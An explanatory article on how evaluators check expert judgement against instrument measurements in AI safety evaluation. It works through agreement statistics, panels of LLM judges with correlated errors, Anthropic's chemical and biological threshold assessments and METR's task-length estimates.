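# How reliable expert judgement is against instrument measurement in AI safety evaluation

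## Expert judgement and instrument measurement in AI safety evaluation

AI safety evaluation assesses what harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is. Developers, government institutes and independent testers do this work, and they use the results to decide, for example, which safeguards a model needs and who may have access to it. Some of their evidence comes from experts in a field who give their opinion of the system, and the rest comes from procedures that produce a number regardless of who runs them.

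Expert judgement is an estimate, forecast, rating or verdict from a person whom the evaluators chose for relevant knowledge, such as a virologist's rating of a model's advice on a scale from 0 to 4. An instrument measurement is a value produced by a fixed procedure, such as a scored test, a timed attempt, a randomised trial or a count from a system's logs. The share of virology questions that a model answers correctly is an instrument measurement. To check a judgement, evaluators compare it with a reference value, which they treat as correct. If engineers estimate how long a programming task takes, and a researcher then times skilled programmers doing it, the average of those times is the reference value. The programmers may have been unusually quick, or the recorded times may have included their lunch break, so a gap between the engineers' estimate and the reference value is not always the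 engineers' mistake.

The most common instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare one model with another or with people. In a randomised controlled trial, evaluators randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. The difference between the groups' results estimates the uplift, the change in what people achieve when they have access to the system. An automated judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs, usually because no simple program could distinguish good answers from bad ones. Its scores count as measurements because the procedure is fixed, but they also depend on expert judgement because domain experts help to write the grading scheme. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European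 Union, recommends checking the judge's scores against human scores on a representative sample.

### Four things evaluators ask of experts

An estimate of a quantity concerns something that already has a value, even if no one has measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports an example in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his commentary on a new model from the AI developer Anthropic. Teams had used the model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on a scientific planning exercise, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 working days. Evaluators could check such an estimate by timing equally qualified teams on the same brief without the model. If the graders are right about Mythos 5.2, this would take each team about three working weeks, which partly explains why evaluators ask graders instead.

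Forecasts concern a result that does not exist yet, such as the score that the best model will reach on a named benchmark by next June, or the outcome of a trial that is still recruiting. The reference value becomes available later, provided that the question specified the test and the date precisely and that somebody runs the test. Until then, the only way to judge a forecast is by the forecaster's past record. Studies of forecasting therefore often compare domain experts with superforecasters, generalists whom the organisers selected for a strong record of accurate predictions, to see whether knowledge of the subject helps more than practice at prediction.

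Experts also report on their own work, for instance on how much faster a model made them. An expert who reports a speed-up has seen only the work done with the model and must estimate how long it would have taken without it, so the report is partly a judgement even though it can look like a measurement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which sets out the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, describes an exercise in which seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. A randomised trial can estimate how people perform without a model, but only as an average over a group, so it could not show what any one of the nine would have managed alone.

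Ratings of outputs, in which a person scores what the model produced on a scale, are the hardest of the four to check. Evaluators can check a rating against an answer key if the question has a known answer, but they mostly use raters when no key exists. In the most dangerous subjects they can't run a full test either, because the only conclusive test of a weapons plan would be to carry it out. That usually leaves them comparing one rater's score with another's, and two raters can agree and both be wrong.

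### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Suppose three security specialists read the description of a hacking task and each estimate that a skilled person would need about four hours. A month later they reread it and give the same estimate. Their judgement is reliable, meaning consistent both between people and over time. Ten skilled people then attempt the task under timed conditions and take twelve hours on average. The specialists' estimate is about eight hours too low, so its accuracy, or closeness to the reference value, is poor. This could happen if all three had read a tidy write-up of the solution that left out the dead ends.

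Agreement among the specialists could not have revealed their shared error. Each specialist's estimate equals *T* + *b* + *e*, where *T* is the true time, *b* is the error they all share and *e* is that specialist's personal error. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels both *T* and *b* and leaves only the difference between the personal errors, so comparing experts gives no information about *b*. Adding experts does not help either, since averaging shrinks the personal errors but leaves the shared one unchanged. In the hacking example, *b* is minus eight hours and every *e* is zero, and only the timed attempts could have revealed this.

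Instruments can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its AI example is an automated judge that systematically favours an answer because of its position on the page. Agreement statistics do not detect such errors, whether the judges are people or machines.

Instruments are not always consistent either. Anthropic has run the Virology Capabilities Test in two software versions. On the older version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the newer one, which supports the reasoning settings of recent models, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so their order reversed even though the models were the same. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. That seems right, and it means a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test does not justify ranking one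 model above another.

Validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a test measures what people wanted to know. If the ten people in the hacking example worked on a practice network with nobody defending it, twelve hours may be an accurate figure for the practice task but a bad one for an attack on a real company. A fourth specialist who had said thirty hours, with a real company in mind, would look badly inaccurate against that reference value, but might have answered the more useful question. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology, in which a model's ability to spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but someone still has to infer the second from the first.

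### Why evaluators use both

Tests can measure only what someone can score. A question with an answer key can test knowledge of virology, but not strategic judgement over a research project lasting many months. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate grading can pull evaluators towards what a machine can score and away from what they set out to study.

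Tests also become less informative as models improve. Recent models have exceeded the highest human scores on many of the automated tasks that Anthropic used to measure their ability to do AI research, and the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. To decide whether the model could replace its research staff, Anthropic relied most on the experience of employees who had used it in their daily work, and they did not find it close to doing so. These employees were reporting on their own work, as in the cases described above, and an important decision depended on their reports. This suggests that evaluators rely most on judgement for the newest models, because they lack adequate instruments, which also leaves them few reference values for checking that judgement.

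No instrument has ever existed for some questions. One is whether a model has severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or behaviour contrary to what its developer intended) that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this "very unlikely" and supports that claim with others graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These ratings draw on experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment, but no measurement procedure produces them directly.

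Waiting for events would not settle such a question either. One expert might put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 2%, and another at 20%. If no catastrophe happens in that time, the evidence favours the first expert by only about 1.2 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second gave it 0.80. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the second expert by 10 to 1, but it comes too late to be useful.

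Expert judgement is still not sufficient alone. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Maike Osborne, a professor at Oxford, complains that capable observers disagree about what current models can do, and that the evidence is too thin and poorly calibrated to resolve the disagreement in most cases. Better measurement is the obvious remedy, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that many existing benchmarks rest on unclear definitions or weak analysis.

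### Both kinds of evidence in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combines expert judgement with instrument measurement to assess whether a model crosses either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

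| Evidence | Kind | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Instrument | 0.58 | 0.221, the average score of experts |
| Two long virology tasks | Instrument | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80, the company's mark for notable ability |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Instrument | All five criteria for 1 pathogen | All five criteria for 10 pathogens |
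| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Instrument | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction | 57 human participants |
| Uplift ratings in chemistry | Expert | Two at the level of a knowledgeable expert, one of 0 | 4, a world-leading expert |
| Uplift ratings in biology | Expert | Median of 2 | 4, a world-leading expert |

Most of the measured values exceed their thresholds, some by a wide margin. The exception is the DNA task, and Anthropic doubts that test because its scoring can pass designs that would not work and fail approaches that would. The expert ratings are lower and more scattered. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and 3 means guidance like that of a knowledgeable specialist. Three chemists working with the same model gave ratings almost as far apart as the scale allows. Part of that spread may come from differences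 between scenarios rather than disagreement, because each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model.

Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and concluded that it does not cross CB-2. The company calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models of this class. The evidence against CB-2 was a list of weaknesses that people had noticed while working with the model, none of which the scores in the table could have shown. The model rarely offered an idea that reviewers found new, built on weak questions without challenging them, sometimes misreported earlier papers' findings, and gave estimates without indicating how uncertain they were.

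Some of the human evidence fits the verdict less well. In the exercise that seven of nine participants thought impossible without the model, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap in expertise, but says the specialists were slightly better at spotting technical details. Five teams are too few to conclude much more.

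In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic again found CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the new model had not improved on several of the weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

Critics have objected less to Anthropic's verdict than to how it was reached. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the decision rests mostly on work with human participants, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three of them judged the chemistry. It also objects that no third party checked the CB-2 claim. Mowshowitz, discussing the later assessment of Mythos 5.2, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that such decisions still come down to "vibes" once the data are in. He wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the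 threshold. This demand is fair, because unless Anthropic sets such a number in advance, no later test result could show that its judgement was mistaken.

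## How agreement is calculated and what an average conceals

Evaluators who compare a judgement with a measurement also need to decide in advance how large a gap they can tolerate. Statistics can show how large the gaps are, but the acceptable size depends on the decision being made. Bland and Altman (1986) made this point for medicine in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, which compared a larger and a smaller meter for recording how fast a person can breathe out. If the readings rarely differed by more than 10 litres a minute, doctors could use either meter, because a gap that small would not change a patient's treatment. If they could differ by 100, that would probably rule out the smaller meter.

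In an invented example, a developer releases a system only if it fails at most 35% of a set of safety tests. Six systems have gone through the tests, and an expert who has not seen the results estimates each system's failure rate.

| System | Measured rate | Expert's estimate | Error (points) | Decision from the test | Decision from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | +15 | Release | Release |
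| B | 20% | 5% | −15 | Release | Release |
| C | 30% | 45% | +15 | Release | Hold |
| D | 40% | 25% | −15 | Hold | Release |
| E | 50% | 65% | +15 | Hold | Hold |
| F | 60% | 45% | −15 | Hold | Hold |

The expert gets four decisions right and two wrong. Holding back system C causes the developer some delay, while releasing system D puts an unsafe system into use.

### Errors, correlation and limits of agreement

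If *d* is the error on one system (the estimate minus the measured value) and *n* is the number of systems, the mean error is Σ*d*/*n*. It shows whether the expert tends to estimate too high or too low. Here it is zero because three errors of +15 cancel three of −15, so the mean error alone would make the expert look perfect.

The mean absolute error, Σ|*d*|/*n*, drops the signs before averaging, so nothing cancels, and in the example it is 15 points. It says nothing about direction. An expert who was 15 points too high on every system would also score 15, although the developer could correct that expert's estimates by subtracting 15 from each. (Both formulas assume that the expert gives a single number. Ranges and probabilities need scoring rules of their own.)

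Correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation starts with (estimate − average estimate) × (measured rate − average measured rate) for each of the six systems. The correlation is the sum of these products divided by √(*A* × *B*), where *A* is the sum of the squared differences from the average for the estimates and *B* is the same sum for the measured rates. In the example, this is 1,300 divided by about 1,962, or 0.66.

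Correlation does not measure agreement, so a value of 0.66 does not show that the ratings agree well. If an expert doubled every correct value, or added 30 to it, the correlation would still be 1. Correlation also depends on how varied the systems are. In the example, it is only 0.5 both within the three safest systems and within the other three, although the errors are the same size throughout. Bland and Altman saw this in their data, where the two meters correlated at 0.94 over everyone tested but at 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90 among people with high ones. An expert who rates a mixture of very weak and very strong models will therefore get a high correlation without much skill.

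Bland and Altman proposed limits of agreement instead:

limits = mean error ± 1.96*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, √[Σ(*d* − mean error)²/(*n* − 1)]. In the example the squared errors add up to 1,350. Dividing by 5 gives 270, and the square root of that is 16.4, so the limits are about −32 and +32 points. If the expert judged more systems like these, about 95% of the errors should fall within those limits. For the two breathing meters the mean difference was only 2 litres a minute, but the limits ran from −80 to +76, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for treating patients. The method has since become standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found it in 85% of agreement studies.

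The limits rest on the assumptions that the errors follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and that their average and spread stay the same over the whole range of measurements. The example breaks the first assumption because every error is exactly 15 points, so the limits are about twice as wide as any error that occurred. The second often fails because larger values tend to have larger errors. In that case, Bland and Altman take logarithms first, which turns the limits into ratios. For one measurement of the heart muscle, they found that the second method gave between 0.80 and 1.27 times the value of the first. Task lengths are an obvious candidate for taking logarithms because they can run from minutes to days, as in the estimates that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared with timed attempts.

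Small samples make the limits uncertain. Each limit has a standard error of about √(3*s*²/*n*), which is 11.6 points in the example, so the upper limit could plausibly be between 2 and 62. Even with 17 people, Bland and Altman could only place their lower limit between −114 and −45. Comparisons in AI safety often involve fewer than 17 experts or systems, and a study that reports limits without their uncertainty will seem more precise than it is.

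Noise in the instrument's measurements also makes the expert look less accurate. Suppose system D would fail 40% of the time in the long run, and the developer tests it 100 times. Chance alone could put the measured rate between about 30% and 50%, so an expert who knew the true rate could still appear to be 10 points out. Bland and Altman recommend measuring everything twice with each method, which shows how much each method's results vary between repeats and how much of the disagreement that variation could explain.

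### Agreement on categories and ratings

Many judgements are verdicts, such as "release" or "hold", and have no errors to average. For these, evaluators commonly use Cohen's kappa, which the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook defines as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the example, expert and test agree on four systems out of six, so *p*ₒ is 0.67. Each would release half the systems, so chance alone would make them agree half the time, and kappa is 0.33. Zero would mean no better than chance, and 1 would mean complete agreement.

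Kappa counts all mistakes equally. If the expert had wrongly held back two safe systems and released no unsafe ones, kappa would still be 0.33. It also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 outputs out of 100 as dangerous, with 2 in common. They agree on 94 outputs, yet kappa is 0.37. If each had flagged half the outputs, the same 94% agreement would have given 0.88. This is a problem for safety work, where dangerous outputs are usually rare.

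Ordinary kappa also counts a 1 against a 2 as no better than a 1 against a 5. A weighted version penalises wider gaps more heavily, and if the penalty is the square of the gap, the result estimates the intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual statistic for ratings on a scale. The ICC is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. For *k* raters and *n* items, one common form is

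ICC = (MSB − MSE)/[MSB + (*k* − 1)MSE + *k*(MSR − MSE)/*n*]

MSB reflects how much the items' average ratings differ, MSR how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE the variation that remains after removing both. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* uses this form of the ICC for three evaluators' ratings of 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions. With the expert and the test as two raters of the six systems, MSB is 655, MSR is 0 and MSE is 135, which gives an ICC of 0.70. This is slightly above the correlation because the expert's and the test's averages are equal, which makes the last term negative.

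An ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten. Some measure absolute agreement and fall if one rater is always a point stricter than the rest, while those that measure only consistency are unaffected by this. An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel, and the figure for the average is always higher. *Better Together*, a study of how people rate intelligence reports, recommends choosing between the single-rater and panel figures according to how the ratings will be used. If one person will do the rating in practice, the panel figure overstates the reliability.

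A second invented expert, who is exactly 30 points too high on all six systems, makes the differences between these measures easier to see.

| Measure | First expert (errors of ±15) | Second expert (always +30) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | +30 |
| Mean absolute error | 15 | 30 |
| Correlation | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Limits of agreement | −32 to +32 | +30 to +30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0 |
| ICC (one rater, absolute agreement) | 0.70 | 0.44 |
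| Unsafe systems released | 1 | 0 |
| Safe systems held back | 1 | 3 |

The second expert does worse on most of the measures, and a developer who followed that expert's advice would release nothing. But once the developer has learned of the constant error from a few measured results, they can make every estimate exact by subtracting 30. They can't correct the first expert's estimates this way, because those errors follow no pattern that the developer could know in advance. Of the measures in the table, only the limits of agreement show both how large the second expert's error is and that it never varies.

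Real studies can also give conflicting figures for the same ratings. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three language models grade 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety. On consistency of tone, the judges had a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows any number of raters, of 0.81, but the average ICC between pairs of judges was 0.28. Keeman and Keeman attribute the high alpha to the judges giving almost everything a 4 or a 5. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because alpha also tends to fall when ratings hardly vary. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could still reach opposite conclusions about how well the judges agreed. Keeman and Keeman also cite a study of model judges on conversations involving psychosis, where kappa was 0.75 over all the criteria together but only 0.34 on one of them.

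### Averaging over experts

So far the errors have cancelled across systems, but that doesn't make the judgement of system D any more accurate. A developer who has to decide about D alone could ask several experts and hope that their errors cancel each other.

Suppose three experts put D's failure rate at 25%, 40% and 70%. Their average is 45%, only 5 points too high. The squared errors of the three are 225, 0 and 900, with a mean of 375, and the variance of their estimates around their own average is 350. The difference between the two is 25, the square of the average's error. This always holds:

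(error of the average)² = mean squared individual error − variance of the judgements

The squared error of a group's average estimate can never exceed the mean squared error of its members. Each expert's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring and averaging these errors eliminates the cross terms, because the differences from the average add up to zero. The members' mean squared error therefore equals the variance of their estimates plus the squared error of the average, and a variance is never negative.

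The political scientist Scott Page made this identity well known as the diversity prediction theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects the inference that more varied opinions make a group more accurate, because the two terms on the right, the experts' average squared error and the variance of their estimates, do not change independently. If the third expert says 100% instead of 70%, the variance triples to 1,050, but the new estimate is further from the truth, and the average rises to 55%, which increases its error from 5 points to 15.

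In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) compared the average forecasts of panels of professional economists with those of the individual members, using 8,650 panel forecasts from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average beat at least half of the members in 66.8% of cases and all of them in 1.7%. In a simulation where economists disagreed just as much but had independent errors and no systematic error, the figures were 99.8% and 16.3%. In the forecasts of national output, panels that disagreed more tended to be less accurate, although the link was weak. Wide disagreement is therefore better treated as a sign of possible error than as an advantage.

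Counting how often individuals beat the crowd's average ignores how much they win or lose by, so Reia and Fontanari are too harsh when they conclude that the crowd does not deserve its reputation. In one panel of 39, about 85% of the members beat the average because four economists' wildly wrong forecasts had pulled it away from the rest. Someone who picked a member at random would probably have beaten the average, but would also have had a one in ten chance of picking one of those four. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses squared error, which penalises such misses heavily, and the conclusion can change under a different measure, such as absolute error. The heavier penalty seems right where a single bad miss could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

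Eighty-five percent of the averages were further from the truth than independent, unbiased errors could easily explain, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on panels. Reia and Fontanari call this bias, but it could also come from surprises that all the economists missed, such as a sudden recession. Bias and shared surprises look the same in any single forecast, and averaging doesn't remove either.

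### Errors that experts share

How much averaging helps depends on how far the experts' errors move together. Let *s* now be the standard deviation of each expert's errors over many systems, and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two experts. When *n* experts' errors are added up, the variance of the total has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*², as in the derivation in *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debate between language models, gives

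variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The term containing *n* shrinks as the panel grows, but the other term, *s*²*r*, stays the same however many experts join. It comes from the error the experts share. In the case of the three security specialists and their hacking task, that error was the eight hours they all left out. With *s* at 15 points, the standard deviation of the panel's error is as follows.

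| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, *n* experts are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. That number can never exceed 1/*r*, a ceiling that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives for interchangeable experts. Even a correlation as low as 0.1 therefore makes an unlimited panel no better than ten independent experts. The table also leaves out any constant error. If all the experts are on average 10 points too high, the expected squared error is the variance plus 100.

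Experts' errors are correlated partly because experts rely on the same information, a cause that *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) examines in forecasting. Experts who have read the same system card will tend to repeat its errors, so it helps to know which experts are likely to share errors. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that when separate groups have errors independent of each other, the best estimate averages within each group first and then weights the groups. Suppose eight colleagues have errors that correlate at 0.5, and two outsiders have errors unrelated to anyone else's. A plain average gives the colleagues 80% of the weight and has a typical error of 9.2 points. Reducing the colleagues' combined weight to 47% lowers the typical error to 7.7 points.

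Estimating *r* takes many items with known answers, which automated judges can assess far more cheaply than people can. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference value was the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where they erred independently, they were right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

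Part of this may reflect the task, since people often disagree about such sentences and the majority answer is not always the only reasonable one. But that can't explain most of it, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Picking one model from each family did not help, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. That estimate is based on random draws from the pooled answers of ordinary annotators, so it is weak evidence about a panel of specialists who trained together.

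The correlation also varies with the judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten openly available models choosing the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for that task, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. On items from the same benchmark, Kohli's nine judges correlated at 0.44 and were equivalent to 1.99. A panel's value therefore has to be measured for the judges and task at hand rather than taken from another study.

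Adding more models to a panel of judges adds little independent judgement. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected verdicts from 32 models on the same kinds of language task and found them worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. They had more success changing the panel's members. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two with weaker ones whose errors were less alike. The new panels had clearly more varied errors and were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A developer choosing judges by their individual scores would have rejected the replacements.

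### From one rater to a panel

When no reference value exists, as when psychiatrists rate a model's answers to people in distress, evaluators cannot calculate errors at all. They can still ask how repeatable a panel's average would be. If one rater's reliability is *R*₁, for instance a single-rater ICC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* similar raters:

*R*ₙ = *nR*₁/[1 + (*n* − 1)*R*₁]

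The same formula applies to test questions. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a benchmark of 50 questions with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. Averaging more raters can raise reliability substantially when each rater is unreliable. The three model judges in *aipsy-judge* had an average ICC of 0.30 on empathy, so the average of their scores would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 21 such judges would reach 0.90.

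This is the formula for the number of independent experts with an extra *R*₁ in the numerator, but here a high correlation is desirable because *R*₁ reflects a correlation between ratings, while the earlier *r* was a correlation between errors. Ratings agree partly because the raters see the same real differences and partly because they make the same mistakes, and Spearman–Brown counts both as reliability.

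Suppose the variance of one rater's scores is 10, of which 4 comes from real differences in quality, 3 from a weakness that all the raters share, such as being impressed by confident prose, and 3 from personal quirks. The first two parts are common to all the raters, so *R*₁ is 0.7, and the formula gives 0.96 for a panel of ten. Averaging ten raters' scores cuts the personal part to 0.3 but doesn't change the other two, so the average has a variance of 7.3, of which only 4, or 55%, reflects quality. A thousand raters would raise that share only to 57%.

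Something like this may have happened with the empathy scores. Keeman and Keeman suspect that the model judges mistake empty reassurance for empathy because their developers trained them in ways that reward warmth. If that is right, 21 judges would produce a very repeatable score that rewarded empty reassurance.

### When a group figure is enough

A group figure is enough when the question is about a group. Suppose the first expert, whose errors have a standard deviation of about 16 points, estimates the failure rates of 25 systems each year. If the errors are independent across systems, the expert's average for a year will typically be about 3 points out, and the estimated change between two years about 5 points out. A fall of 15 points in the average failure rate would show up clearly, even though any one estimate might be 30 points wrong. The second expert's constant error cancels when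 one year's average is subtracted from the other's, so that expert would get the trend exactly right.

The trend is wrong if the error changes between the things being compared, for example if newer models write more fluently and raters mistake fluency for safety. Keeman and Keeman found a case where the error depended on which model's messages the judge was grading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most lenient of their three judges overall, which alone would not have distorted a comparison between chatbots. But it gave messages from its own model family an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave the same messages 3.16, so any ranking by that judge would have favoured Google's model.

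A decision about one system depends on the error in that system's estimate. With limits of agreement of ±32 points and a release limit of 35%, the developer could decide from the first expert's estimate alone only if it was below 3% or above 67%. None of the six estimates falls in either range, so the developer would have to test every system. The expert could still be useful for choosing which to test first.

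A larger panel helps only modestly when a system is close to the limit and the experts' errors are correlated. System D fails 40% of its tests, so experts who underestimate its failure rate by just over 5 points would release it. If errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points, one expert would release D 37% of the time. A hundred experts whose errors correlate at 0.4 would release it 30% of the time, and ten with independent errors 15% of the time. Recruiting people who work from different evidence helps more than recruiting many, and for a system this close to the limit, a longer test would probably help more than either.

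Averages can also hide a failure that some of the judges flagged. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8% of replies to users in crisis as failures, while Gemini flagged 9.7%. Gemini's scores for handling a crisis were nearly two points higher, on the 0-to-5 scale, than those of a psychologist who rated a sample of the messages. The psychologist was the only human rater and had helped to design the scale, so the comparison shows the direction of Gemini's error better than its size. Whichever judge was right, one high score can outweigh two low ones. If two judges give a dangerous reply 2 and the third gives it 5, the average is 3, and the reply passes a threshold of 3. A developer could avoid this by sending a reply to a human reviewer whenever any judge flags it, but this would mean more false alarms.

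## Estimates of task length against timed human attempts

Researchers have compared expert estimates with measurements most thoroughly for task length. METR needs these lengths to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

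### How METR fits the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. A model attempts each task about eight times, and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values are the ones that make the recorded successes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/β), so it is further below the 50% horizon when the curve is flatter.

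The formula represents each task by its human time, *t*, so METR can't use a task without one. If that time is wrong, the formula places the model's results on the task at the wrong point on the curve.

### Where the human times come from

Kwa and colleagues timed contractors who had about five years' relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The length of a timed task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which suits times that vary by multiples. Human times were available for 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the other 21, partly from informal test runs and from similar tasks that someone had completed.

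Most of the longest tasks have only an estimated length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for only five of them. The horizons of the most capable models depend heavily on these long tasks, and therefore on estimates.

The timed attempts also contain errors. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longer often gave up. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work makes tasks look longer. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A measured time is therefore a good reference value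 only for people who know as much about the project as those METR timed.

### How far the estimates were out

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of the errors in timed and estimated task lengths. For the timed attempts, it calculated how far individual times spread around their geometric mean on tasks that several people had completed. For the estimates, it compared researchers' estimates with timed results obtained later, which it treated as the true lengths.

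About 80% of single timed attempts were within 3 times the reference length, and about 80% of estimates were within 4 times. The standard deviations of the errors, in natural logarithms, were 0.78 and 1.05. The factor that covers 80% of cases is *e* raised to 1.28 times the standard deviation, and for 95% the multiplier is 1.96 instead. The 95% range for one estimate is therefore a factor of *e*^2.06, or nearly 8, in either direction. A task estimated at four hours could take half an hour or more than a day.

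Single timed attempts are not much more reliable than single estimates. If errors are independent and unbiased, taking the geometric mean of two people's estimates reduces the log standard deviation from 1.05 to 0.74, slightly less than that of one timed attempt. An estimate also costs far less than paying someone to do the task. Estimates may be more accurate than this suggests, because some of the 1.05 could be noise in the timed results. But the comparison covers only tasks that someone completed. METR relies on estimates partly for tasks that nobody finished, and researchers may well be worse at judging those.

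Averages over many tasks are much more accurate than single estimates. With one estimate for each of 100 tasks, the log standard deviation of the average error is 1.05/√100, or 0.105. The geometric mean of the estimates should then be within about 23% of the true geometric mean, even though any single estimate could be off by a factor of nearly 8.

| Source of the length | Log standard deviation | 80% range (factor) | 95% range (factor) |
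|---|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Average of 10 independent estimates | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average of 100 independent estimates | 0.105 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Average of 100 estimates, errors correlated at 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

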